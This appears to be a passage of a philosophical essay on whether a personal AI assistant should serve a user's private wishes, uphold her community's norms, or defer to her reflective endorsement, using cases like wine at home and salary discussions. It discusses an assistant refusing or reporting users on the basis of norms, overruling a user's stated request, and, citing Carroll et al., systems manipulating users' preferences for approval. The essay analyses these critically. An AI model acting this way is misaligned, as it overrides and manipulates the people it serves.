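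To find out what such rules might do for a group, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. In each encounter, one agent has a chance to break a rule in front of a victim and a bystander, and complies only if the bystander is the type who punishes. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Under both kinds of rule, the members learn whether the bystander would have punished, and punishers lose a small amount by showing that they would.

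The agents don't know how many punishers there are. They estimate the proportion as α/(α + β), where α and β start at values that represent past experience and each rises by 1 with every punisher or non-punisher observed. In a stable group they start at 30 and 20, which gives 0.60, and one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. The researchers then lowered the agents' confidence by starting α and β at 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.60, but a single non-punisher now reduces it to 1.2/3, or 0.40, and makes the group seem not worth belonging to.

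Silly rules let members gather this evidence without risking a loss. When nine encounters in ten concerned silly rules, about three quarters of the shaken groups survived for 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down. When most members really had stopped punishing, so staying harmed them, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. These results depended on members losing little by showing they were ready to punish. When they lost more, groups with many silly rules collapsed even though nothing was wrong.

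Köster and colleagues found a different benefit, using agents that learned entirely by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a small world eating coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point. Agents could also zap one another with a beam; the agent that fired it lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

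The experiment had three conditions. In the first, nothing was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, so an agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that then zapped it gained a net 15 points. In the third, the same penalty also applied to eating a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it, because its effect came too long after the mistake for them to learn from it alone. The group with the taboo earned more overall, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the harmless taboo increased earnings further for part of the training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth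 and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The gap in the fourth period was large, at about 1.4 times the standard deviation between populations. There was no significant benefit in the other seven periods.

Köster and colleagues' explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, because they punish in the same way whichever taboo another agent has broken. Once they punish quickly and reliably, agents more easily learn what to avoid, including the poison.

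### From simulated agents to human communities

These simulations show that a rule without a direct benefit can help a group, and under what conditions, but not that abstinence or any other human rule actually does so. Köster and colleagues write that higher payoffs in the simulation don't justify concluding that silly rules evolved because of those payoffs. They chose the taboos, rewarded the agents for punishing, and used populations of 12, which they consider too small to represent human societies.

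The agents also lost little by obeying the harmless taboo, since it covered only one of 24 kinds of berry in a world with plenty of them. A person whose community forbids her to drink, or to marry whom she likes, may lose far more than the community gains from an extra chance to practise. The studies are also less independent than they may appear, since Gillian Hadfield is a coauthor of both simulations, the paper on contracts, and *Reading the Room*.

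Even so, the simulations weaken the argument that an assistant should help a user get around a norm when it can't find anyone who benefits from that norm. Someone may benefit without the assistant knowing.

The simulations, however, offer little support for refusing to order a bottle for the user to drink at home. In both, the benefit comes from what members see each other do. When the user refuses wine at her aunt's table, her relatives learn that the rules still hold. They would see neither her drinking alone at home nor her assistant refusing to order the bottle. The value of silly rules is therefore a reason for the assistant not to help her drink openly at a community dinner, but hardly a reason not to help her drink alone at home.

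### The standards of a role

An assistant could take its norms from its role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, rather than from its user's community. They think a narrow tool can follow criteria specific to its task, but a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, because it works across so many areas of a person's life that her preferences will change and conflict.

One objection to setting such standards by adding up everyone's preferences is that this confuses a judgement under a particular norm with a judgement about what is best overall. The user's aunt may be certain that drinking breaks the community's rule and still not want a machine to stop her niece. If she were surveyed only on whether drinking is wrong, her answer would not show that she opposes the machine stepping in.

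*Contractualism* is the view that rules get their authority from what the people they affect could agree to. Negotiating every decision would be far too slow, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, with more or less effort depending on the case. Often an existing rule is good enough. When it isn't, the system can consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or work out what bargain those affected would strike. The paper also proposes limits on how far a user may steer her assistant. The assistant should not be able to harm others severely or permanently, or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. A bottle of wine at home is well within these limits.

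People act differently with friends, family and colleagues. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they choose how to act largely by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and argues that the same holds for machines. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers would be out of place from one that handles customer complaints, so what is appropriate for an assistant depends on what kind of assistant it is as well as on whom it is talking to.

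The standards of the assistant's role can differ from the community's norms because they apply to different parties. The rule against alcohol applies to the community's members, and the assistant isn't one. Its role concerns what assistants owe users in general, and many people with a stake in that have never heard of this community. Human professions work the same way. A doctor who practises among people who abstain still owes a patient a straight answer about how much alcohol is safe with her medicine.

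The community might also have a rule against *supplying* alcohol to members, which would apply to a local shopkeeper. Whether it applies to the assistant depends on what users and communities have agreed assistants are for. Members could set up their own grocery service that sells no alcohol, and anyone who chose it would know about the restriction. That is quite different from a general assistant starting to apply the rule because it has worked out who a user's relatives are.

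Role standards therefore support upholding the community's norm less than one might expect from a theory built on norms. They do support upholding the rota, since few people would agree to assistants that help users leave their colleagues with the work.

### Unjust and outdated norms

Some norms deserve no support. In the pay case, an office norm against discussing salaries may mainly benefit a firm that underpays some of its staff. An assistant that upheld the norm would then help the firm at its user's expense.

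A norm can also be out of date. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues gave an agent one reward for completing a task and another for following social norms. The second reward came from a classifier that Frazier and others had trained earlier on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which one boy always behaves badly and the other behaves like a model child of his time. In one test, the agent played a superhero who could shoot a bank robber or take longer and persuade him to surrender. The comic is a sensible guide in that case, but *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that even children's stories from ten or twenty years ago may teach parenting norms that people have since dropped. A robot that can't discard such norms quickly may help to perpetuate them.

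The norm's defenders have a good answer to the objection that rules become outdated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the machine to keep observing its community, so it should notice when members no longer mind a rule being broken. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* adds that a system can interpret a rule by its purpose. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles no longer applies once the emergency is over. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect systems that rely on judgement to cope better with changing circumstances than systems that follow fixed rules.

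Injustice is harder to answer, because an unjust norm can be up to date. An assistant that accurately predicted what the office would punish would tell the underpaid employee to keep quiet. Contractualists can say that she could reasonably refuse to agree to the silence, so the norm has no authority over her. I think this is the right answer, but it gives up part of the original position. The assistant would then uphold a norm because the people it binds could accept it, and their community's enforcement would no longer be enough.

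### More than one community

"The community's norm" also implies that there is only one community. The wine drinker has relatives who abstain and friends who drink, and those friends may have their own norms, such as bringing a bottle when someone cooks for you. The employee in the silent office may belong to a professional association whose members compare salaries freely. An assistant that enforces the stricter rule favors one group over the other.

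Which norm applies often depends on the setting. People regularly follow one rule at a family dinner and another with friends, and an assistant that keeps track of where a user is and whom she is with could do the same. If her aunt doesn't allow wine at the table but her friends do, the assistant could leave it off the shopping list for the family dinner and include it on the list for her friends.

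When she is alone at home on a Friday evening, she is in neither setting. Someone who wants to uphold the family's rule there has to claim that it applies to her everywhere. That may be true if she sees herself as someone who abstains and makes exceptions only to be polite to her friends, but it may not be if she sees abstaining as a rule of her parents' house. The answer depends on how she understands her own membership, and the community can't settle that for her.

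### Who may enforce a norm

Even if the norm is just and applies to her at home, it doesn't follow that her assistant may make her keep it. Enforcing a rule on others needs a separate justification from following it yourself. A guest who takes off his shoes at the door, for example, has no business checking whether other guests have done the same.

The aunt has some standing to object if her niece drinks, because she keeps the rule herself and her niece could reproach her for breaking it. If she reproaches people unfairly, they can argue with her or stop inviting her. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the enforcers are also members of the group. They lose a little each time they enforce a rule, and they depend on the same rules. The assistant differs from these enforcers because it gives up nothing to keep the rule, and the family can't exclude it from the next dinner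 if it reproaches someone unfairly.

How the assistant learns of a breach also matters. The aunt can object to what happens in front of her, but the assistant knows about the wine because its user let it read her receipts and messages to do her shopping. If it uses that access to hold her to the rule, it gives the community a view into her home that she never agreed to.

One argument for upholding a norm is that refusing to enforce it also has effects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether machines that ignore silly rules, such as a large number of self-driving cars among human drivers, would leave people with less evidence about whether their rules still hold. They also ask whether machines that enforced such rules would harden them and make them less informative. They leave both questions open, and open questions about groups are a weak basis for claiming authority over a particular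 person.

A user can herself give an assistant the authority to hold her to a rule. If she says, "I'm trying not to drink this year, so don't let me order any", the assistant should hold her to it, since it would be enforcing her own resolution. An employer that supplies an assistant to its staff can also give it instructions, but that authority comes from being one of the assistant's principals, not from the community's norm.

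How much authority the assistant needs depends on what it does. A *reminder* needs the least, provided that it tells the user something she may have overlooked. If she orders wine for Friday and her parents are coming to dinner that evening, the assistant should mention the clash. If she will be alone, she already knows that her family doesn't drink, so reminding her can only work as a reproach. Reproaches do have an effect. *Punish and Voice*, which compared punishment, messages and sanctions in a laboratory game about contributing to a common good, concludes that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a signal about the norm. A reminder from an assistant that can also refuse her request could feel like the start of a punishment.

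In the pay case, a reminder would be useful when the employee drafts a message asking a coworker what he earns. The assistant could say that people in the office don't usually discuss pay and that the question may make him uncomfortable, then help her word it tactfully. She doesn't need a reminder while she is only reading salary surveys, because the norm doesn't cover that.

*Declining* needs more justification. If the assistant doesn't order alcohol for anybody, perhaps because it can't check the buyer's age, it isn't holding this user to her family's rule. But if it orders wine for other customers and refuses her because of who her relatives are, it is enforcing that rule, and she could fairly ask who gave it the authority. Refusing to tell the employee whether her pay is low would be worse. The office norm is about what colleagues say to each other, and published salary figures don't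 break it. She would lose information she may need, for the sake of a custom that may be costing her money.

Declining is easier to defend in the rota case. The assistant can refuse to write a false excuse because it would harm the colleague who would have to cover, and that reason doesn't depend on any authority to enforce norms.

*Reporting* needs the most authority, and the assistant has none in these cases. If it told the aunt about the wine, it would reveal what its user had confided and expose the user to a punishment that it could neither limit nor undo. If it told a manager that the employee had been looking into her pay, the employee might lose her job over something the office norm doesn't forbid. A relative or colleague who found out by chance would at least have to decide whether to tell, and then face the user afterwards.

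## The case for deferring to what the user would endorse on reflection

An assistant that serves the private goal treats the taste for wine as what the user really wants, and one that upholds the norm holds her to the rule whatever she wants. Neither considers what she thinks of the taste or the norm. Her choices at the fifteen dinners are consistent with any of three attitudes. She might drink with her friends, regret it the next morning and wish wine didn't appeal to her. She might instead reject the norm and be a little ashamed of how fast she says "just water" when her aunt looks over. Or she might like having water at one table and wine at the other, and see nothing to resolve.

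Under the third answer, the assistant helps the user get wine only if she would approve of that desire after informed and unpressured thought. The first woman gets no bottle because she would not approve of wanting it, rather than because her community forbids it. The second may need more than a bottle, because she would like to stop being afraid of her aunt and discreet deliveries would only make the fear easier to live with. The third woman needs very little help from anyone.

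### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the standard vocabulary for this in 1971. Many animals have desires, and some even seem to deliberate. Frankfurt thought that what sets persons apart is that they also have desires about their desires. Teaching notes from Pomona College collect his definitions:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as drink a glass of wine.
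- A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
- A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Someone can have a second-order desire without the matching volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, the user might like having a taste for wine because it gives her something to talk about with friends, but not want to act on that taste when she's at home.

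Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving, and when he does, he can say that "a force other than his own" made him take the drug. The wanton addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He would take the drug even if he weren't, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely because he wants to act on his desire for it.

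Some people who follow norms resemble the willing addict. A user whose community would punish her for drinking might abstain no matter what she thought of the rule, and also be glad to abstain. An assistant that helped her escape the pressure would be working against her. So a large norm weight isn't evidence that she resents the norm.

One more number brings this into the choice model. Let *e* be the share of the norm's measured weight that she would want it to have on a Friday evening at home. The choice she would endorse is then

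log-odds of wine, as she would endorse them = *r* − *e* × *w* = 1.4 − 4.4*e*

If *e* is 0, she wants the norm to have no influence at home, and the chance that she includes wine is 0.80. If *e* is 1, she wants it to have as much influence as it does at her aunt's table, and the chance is 0.05. The chance falls to one half when *e* is about 0.32, so she would more likely than not leave the wine out if she endorsed even a third of the pressure she feels.

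But *e* makes no difference to any of the fifteen choices, which *r* and *w* already explain. Observing another fifty dinners would make the estimates of *r* and *w* more precise but leave *e* as uncertain as before. Evidence about *e* has to come from elsewhere, such as what she says to a friend afterwards. It's also possible that *e* doesn't exist yet, because she may never have wondered why she abstains. In that case, she is like the wanton addict on this one subject, and like Bicchieri's truthful man before anyone asked him about his honesty.

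### What a better-informed self would advise

Frankfurt's test takes the user's attitudes as they are, even if they rest on mistakes. A second family of theories is meant to correct for those mistakes. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, traces these theories back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and explains how they developed. On one version, a person's good is what he would want if he were fully informed. This explains why it wouldn't be good for a man to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, even though he wants to. But the theory fails for someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times, because a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no desire to look.

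Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids the problem. He proposed that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. The idealised self acts as an adviser who knows everything relevant, but the wants that count are those she has for the ordinary person, with all that person's limits.

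In the wine case, the adviser knows how the bottle would taste on Friday, how the user's mother would react if she found it, and whether two glasses a week would stay at two. She also knows what the relatives do in their own homes, which matters because in Bicchieri's definition a norm's influence on someone depends on her beliefs about other people. If the user abstains because she thinks all her cousins abstain, but several of them drink, then full information removes part of the norm weight. The advice still has to suit the actual user. If she would lie awake worrying about the empty bottle in the recycling, the adviser might tell her to drink at a friend's house, even though the adviser knows that nobody looks in the bins.

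Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), similarly appeals to an idealized self to explain what a person has reason to do. This fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has worked her desires into a coherent whole. Smith thinks that everyone who did this would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. The desires that count are therefore ones all fully rational people would share, and the user's taste for wine is one of the circumstances. Smith's theory and Railton's may well support the same advice about a bottle at home, but they could support different advice about the on-call rota. Railton's formula concerns the employee's own good, and a free Thursday night may be good for him. Smith's concerns what he has reason to do, and fully rational people would presumably also consider the colleague who has to answer the alarm.

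Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind full-information theories: a person's good must connect with what moves her or could move her, and her informed motives are an improvement on her uninformed ones. Together they make a strong case for deferring to what the user would endorse on reflection. The first counts against an assistant that enforces a rule its user would reject if she were informed, and the second counts against one that quickly acts on a taste it has inferred from five dinners.

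David Enoch has questioned whether the two intuitions fit together, asking why we should correct a person's desires if they are what make things good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports his analogy of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. Sobel replies that the information is meant to show a person what her options are really like. When an ice-cream maker wants to know which flavour someone prefers, it makes sense for the taster to cleanse her palate between samples, and doing so doesn't assume that there is a correct flavour.

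Sobel's reply justifies some kinds of help with reflection better than others. It supports telling the user what her cousins actually do or what the wine costs, which is like cleansing her palate. Trying to remove her "biases" needs a further argument, since a system that had only her restaurant bills to go on might classify her loyalty to her parents as a bias. *On the limits of idealized values* lists both full information and the elimination of biases among the procedures theorists have used.

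### Asking her or predicting her

To defer to what a user would endorse on reflection, an assistant can give her the facts and time to think and then ask for her decision, or it can predict what she would decide and act on that.

A commenter on the LessWrong post describes how prediction might work. A machine would first build an accurate model of how the person makes decisions. It would separate what she values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with better ones, and run the model again, perhaps for longer than she would have spent thinking. This would handle the bleach example, because the model shows that the man wants water and the machine can correct his belief about which glass holds it. The commenter concedes that an accurate model of a person would be very messy and that extracting coherent advice from it isn't trivial.

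The wine drinker may have no false belief to replace. She knows what wine tastes like and what her family thinks of it. How far she wants the norm to count is still open, and the model doesn't contain that number. To predict her reflection, the assistant would have to guess *e* from people who seem similar or from hints in her messages, and then act on the guess. Quiet help already had the difficulty of acting on an inference about her, and this approach adds a second inference.

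The second inference is also harder to check. If the assistant predicts that she will choose red over white and she chooses white, it learns that it was wrong. If it predicts that she would endorse a bottle on reflection and puts one in the basket, she may keep it without ever reflecting, and the assistant will count its prediction as correct. It could even use such a prediction to overrule her. She has asked it not to suggest alcohol, but a sufficiently confident assistant might ignore that request on the grounds that she would reconsider it if she were less afraid.

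Asking takes time and can be awkward, but it can reveal things the assistant could not have inferred from the calendar. Suppose the assistant tells the employee on the rota, "Your last four trips fell in on-call weeks. Is there something about the rota you'd like to change?" He might realise that he has been avoiding on-call duty and decide to stop. He might also say that he doesn't mind being woken, but that Thursday is the one night he has his daughter, in which case he needs to swap that shift rather than find an excuse to miss it.

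Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go along. If so, the employee formed his preference for swapping Thursdays when the question came up, and his assistant couldn't have found it earlier by looking harder. This is a further reason to ask, but it also means that whoever asks influences the answer.

### Is there a single ideal self?

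The prediction method assumes that a fully informed version of the user would give definite advice. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable, and the LessWrong post distinguishes four objections in his work.

The first objection is that a person's outlook changes, so she has a different idealised self at each time, and these selves may disagree. The second and third assume that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one makes it impossible to judge another fairly. The idealised self would then have to live every life in turn, forgetting each one before the next and remembering them all at the end. The second objection is that she might misjudge a life because remembering it is so unlike living it, and the third is that the process might drive her mad. The fourth is that an idealised self accustomed to perfection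 might conclude that the ordinary person, whose existence is so limited by comparison, would be better off dead.

Rosati (1995), who called these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, raises two related objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, the adviser may not care about what the person cares about. She needs empathy to understand how it hurts people to hear their faults listed, but if the person she advises has none, it is unclear why he should be moved by what she wants for him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-lover wants him to order the pie. Second, Rosati doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate obtuseness changes a person's tastes, and someone flexible enough to appreciate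 both lives might have no character left on which to base a preference.

Rosati also argues that the account identifies a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replies that her ideals should count among her motives. A user's wish to become someone who doesn't need wine would then be weighed alongside her liking for wine.

Norlin points out that Rosati never quite shows that an ideal adviser is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. A theory based on what the person would want if they knew everything they were *capable* of knowing might survive. This seems to be enough for a decision about a bottle of wine on a Friday. The user has drunk wine and has gone without, and neither experience has made her unable to appreciate the other. But Sobel and Rosati would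 be right to worry if she were wondering whether to leave her community altogether. Ten years outside it would change what she found important, as would ten more years inside, and an assistant would not know which of those two future selves was wiser.

The LessWrong post suggests a *parliament* in place of the single adviser. A machine simulates several versions of the person, each developed along a different path, and they vote and trade with each other. Suppose one version of the user is as she is today, one has spent ten years mostly among her friends, and one has stayed close to her family. The first two favour the bottle by 1 and 2 units, and the third opposes it by 5. A simple vote allows the bottle by two to one, but adding up the strengths of their preferences gives −2 and forbids it. With trading, the third version might accept a bottle at home if the other two agreed never to lie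 to her parents about it.

The post's main defence is that its parliament only has to *estimate* what is good for someone, whereas ideal-advisor theories try to define it and so need a correct answer in every case. An assistant also only has to estimate, and a rough estimate can be good enough. But the example shows that the result may depend on how the votes are counted, and a developer would be choosing the counting method on the user's behalf. If asked, she could have negotiated the same bargain with herself in a few minutes.

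### Where the questions stop

Frankfurt's theory has a different weakness. The user may want her taste for wine to guide her choices, and then wonder whether she wants to be someone who wants that. If a second-order volition has authority over a first-order desire, a third-order volition should have authority over the second-order one, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this merely forbids the next question, and wrote, "This is arbitrary" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Frankfurt later conceded that the notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he turned to *satisfaction*, meaning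 that the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves her. Smith raises a more basic difficulty, which Sobel mentions in a footnote. If desires are all there is to go on, it isn't clear why a second-order desire should take priority over a stronger first-order one.

Satisfaction is the more usable test for an assistant because the user can say whether she is at ease with a decision, even if no one can say what order of desire she has reached. If she says, "I'll have a bottle at home, and I'm fine with that", the assistant has no reason to ask whether she also endorses being fine with it. If she orders a bottle every week and cancels the order every Thursday, she plainly isn't at ease, and the subject may be worth raising again.

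However, someone can be at ease for bad reasons. *Disputing Autonomy (2008)* distinguishes two kinds of reply to the regress. *Structural* replies, such as Frankfurt's, concern how a person's attitudes fit together now. The paper counts Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele among the defenders of *procedural* replies, which also concern how she came to have those attitudes. Her history matters here because the community whose norm she is assessing raised her.

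### Values the community taught

Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An *adaptive preference* is one that a person has formed by adjusting to restricted options. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines the process as unconsciously altering one's preferences in light of the available options. Such preferences raise a doubt about reflection, because a user who asks herself whether she approves of abstaining has to judge by some standard, and she learned her standards from people who abstain. If she concludes that the rule is a good one, it is unclear whether she has endorsed it or only repeated it.

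If such endorsements always settled the matter, norms that restrict people would be very hard to criticise. But ruling out every value a person was taught would leave none to count. Her friends taught her things too, perhaps including that people who follow family rules are timid, and so did the books that shaped her assistant's language model. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes the resulting difficulty for a theory that bases well-being on a person's attitudes, which has to separate the flawed attitudes from the sound ones while leaving the final say to that person.

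Philosophers disagree about whether to look at what someone values or only at how she came to value it. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes an approach on which an autonomous person may hold any values, provided she accepts them on her own. On another approach, values that clearly damage her are a sign that she lacks autonomy. Martha Nussbaum's work on women in poor countries is closer to the second. She judges people's situations by a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, and doesn't treat a deprived woman's contentment as proof that she lacks nothing. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), urges outsiders who work in development aid to deliberate with the people concerned. She too uses a conception of basic flourishing to identify suspect preferences, but she thinks suspicion justifies starting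 a conversation with the person, not overriding her.

Khader's approach suits an assistant better than Nussbaum's list. An assistant that overrode its user because her values failed a test of flourishing would be upholding a norm again, this time its developer's. An assistant can often simply restore the missing option and see whether the user's preference changes. Unlike the wine drinker, the employee in the silent office may not have had both options. If she says she has never cared much about money, her assistant can show her what other firms pay for the same job. If she still doesn't care, her answer will be better evidence of what she values than it was before.

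### Asking 500 people what they value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect considered values from 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted a target for training language models, not advice for one user, but their interviews resemble what an assistant would have to do to learn what its user would endorse on reflection.

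Each participant chose one of three prompts: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when replying. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to in such choices, or about a time when they had lived by that value. Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a *values card*, a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves.

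GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Participants read three and judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered in the old one or balanced it with something else. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair.

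People using this method only have to judge whether one step is an improvement, so it doesn't require an all-knowing adviser. It might also help the wine drinker. If someone asked her what she attends to when she refuses a glass, she might say "whether my mother can relax at her own table". That value gives her a reason to abstain at family dinners, but not when she is alone on a Friday.

The graph would be less useful to her because it records what a majority of Americans considered wiser. An assistant that applied it to her would be replacing her community's norm with a larger community's. The stories are also a problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. High satisfaction doesn't rule this out, since people persuaded by a story are usually satisfied too. The study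 also doesn't show how a trained assistant would behave, because the researchers were still fine-tuning a model on a larger graph when they wrote the paper.

### Who steers the reflection

A personal assistant has more opportunity to sway its user than three short stories do, and its training may give it an incentive to do so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, and the system loses 100 points. Once he believes them, he wants more, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

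The same arithmetic applies to wine. Suppose the user feels bound by the norm at home, so she rates a bottle at −3.0, but the assistant can talk her out of her scruples during the first week. She then rates each later bottle at +1.4, and the running total turns positive on the fourth Friday, at +1.2. The assistant can bring her to sincerely endorse the wine without lying, just by asking "Do you ever feel your family holds you back?" more often than "What would you miss if you stopped keeping the rule?"

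Judging everything by a user's original values doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns when he might have come to question them. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Still, they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

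The practical precautions are ordinary. The developer shouldn't reward the assistant for the answer the user reaches, or for the orders that follow from it. The assistant should present the considerations on both sides and encourage her to talk to another person. Timing also matters, because she can think more freely on a Tuesday, when her basket is empty, than on a Friday evening, when the delivery slot is about to close. If she changes her mind in a month, she should be able to stop the wine as easily as she started it.

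## How sure the assistant must be before it acts, and when it should ask

An assistant may have misread its user, however it weighs her private goals against a norm. The fifteen dinners are consistent with at least three explanations. She may want wine and fear her community's disapproval, she may dislike wine and drink it with friends because refusing would seem rude, or she may have resolved to abstain and give in whenever somebody opens a bottle. A wine delivery on Friday would please her in the first case, puzzle her in the second and make it harder for her to abstain in the third.

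### Three explanations of fifteen dinners

More dinners wouldn't necessarily help. The choice model put the user's private reward from wine at 1.4 and the weight of the abstinence norm at 4.4. Suppose instead that her private reward is −3.0 and that a drinking norm among her friends adds 4.4 at their table. With *n* equal to 1 at community dinners and 0 elsewhere, both explanations give the same log-odds of wine:

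1.4 − 4.4*n* = −3.0 + 4.4(1 − *n*)

The assistant couldn't learn whether she likes wine from a thousand more dinners of these two kinds, but it might from an evening she spends alone, because she would have neither group's expectations to meet. If each group's norm affects her only at that group's dinners, the chance that she drinks alone is 0.80 if she likes wine and 0.05 if she doesn't. A woman who is failing to keep her own resolution is harder to identify, because her numbers can be exactly the same as those of the woman who fears her community. The two women differ in whether the 1.4 measures something she wants or something she is trying to resist.

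Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward.

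Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd ones are about as simple as any can be. Applied to the wine drinker, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is a fixed routine.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does on each occasion.
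- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks her worst option.

A sensible account of a person has to include how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They do show that for any sensible account, there is another of similar length in which all her wants are reversed and she systematically defeats herself.

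These results hold even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so closer surveillance wouldn't help. Even the evening alone helps only if the assistant assumes people tend to choose what they like. Yet people judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observation alone.

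An assistant also needs such assumptions, and its developer has to choose them. The wine model assumes that the user picks better options more often than worse ones. If she keeps failing at a resolution, every lapse then counts as evidence that she likes wine. A developer could add the assumption that regret the next morning counts against the previous night's choice. Most people would probably accept that, but records of what she chose at dinner could not establish it.

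### Behaviour that a person regrets

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

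One model of someone scrolling through a feed has two decision-makers. An impulsive system takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective system decides the rest of the time. Someone who wants to see two items, but whose impulsive system responds to four items in five, will see six on average, as will someone who wants six and has no such impulses. A platform that only counts items will treat them as equally satisfied.

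Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption when they treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones. This assumption works well for crisps, but less well for the wine drinker, whose reflective judgement may repeat what her community taught her.

They also suggest evidence beyond the behaviour itself. A platform can survey people after a session, check whether they choose to come back, and see who voluntarily switches on tools for self-control, such as reminders to take a break. Similar evidence would help with the wine:

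| | She wants wine and fears her community | She dislikes wine and fits in with her friends | She is failing at her own resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends all order water | She may still order wine | She orders water | She orders water, relieved |
| She writes to a friend the next day | She enjoyed the evening | She complains about the toasts | She wishes she had refused |
| The shop offers to hide alcohol | She declines | She doesn't mind either way | She accepts |

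None of these signs is conclusive. A woman who fears her relatives might hide alcohol on a shared account to avoid suspicion.

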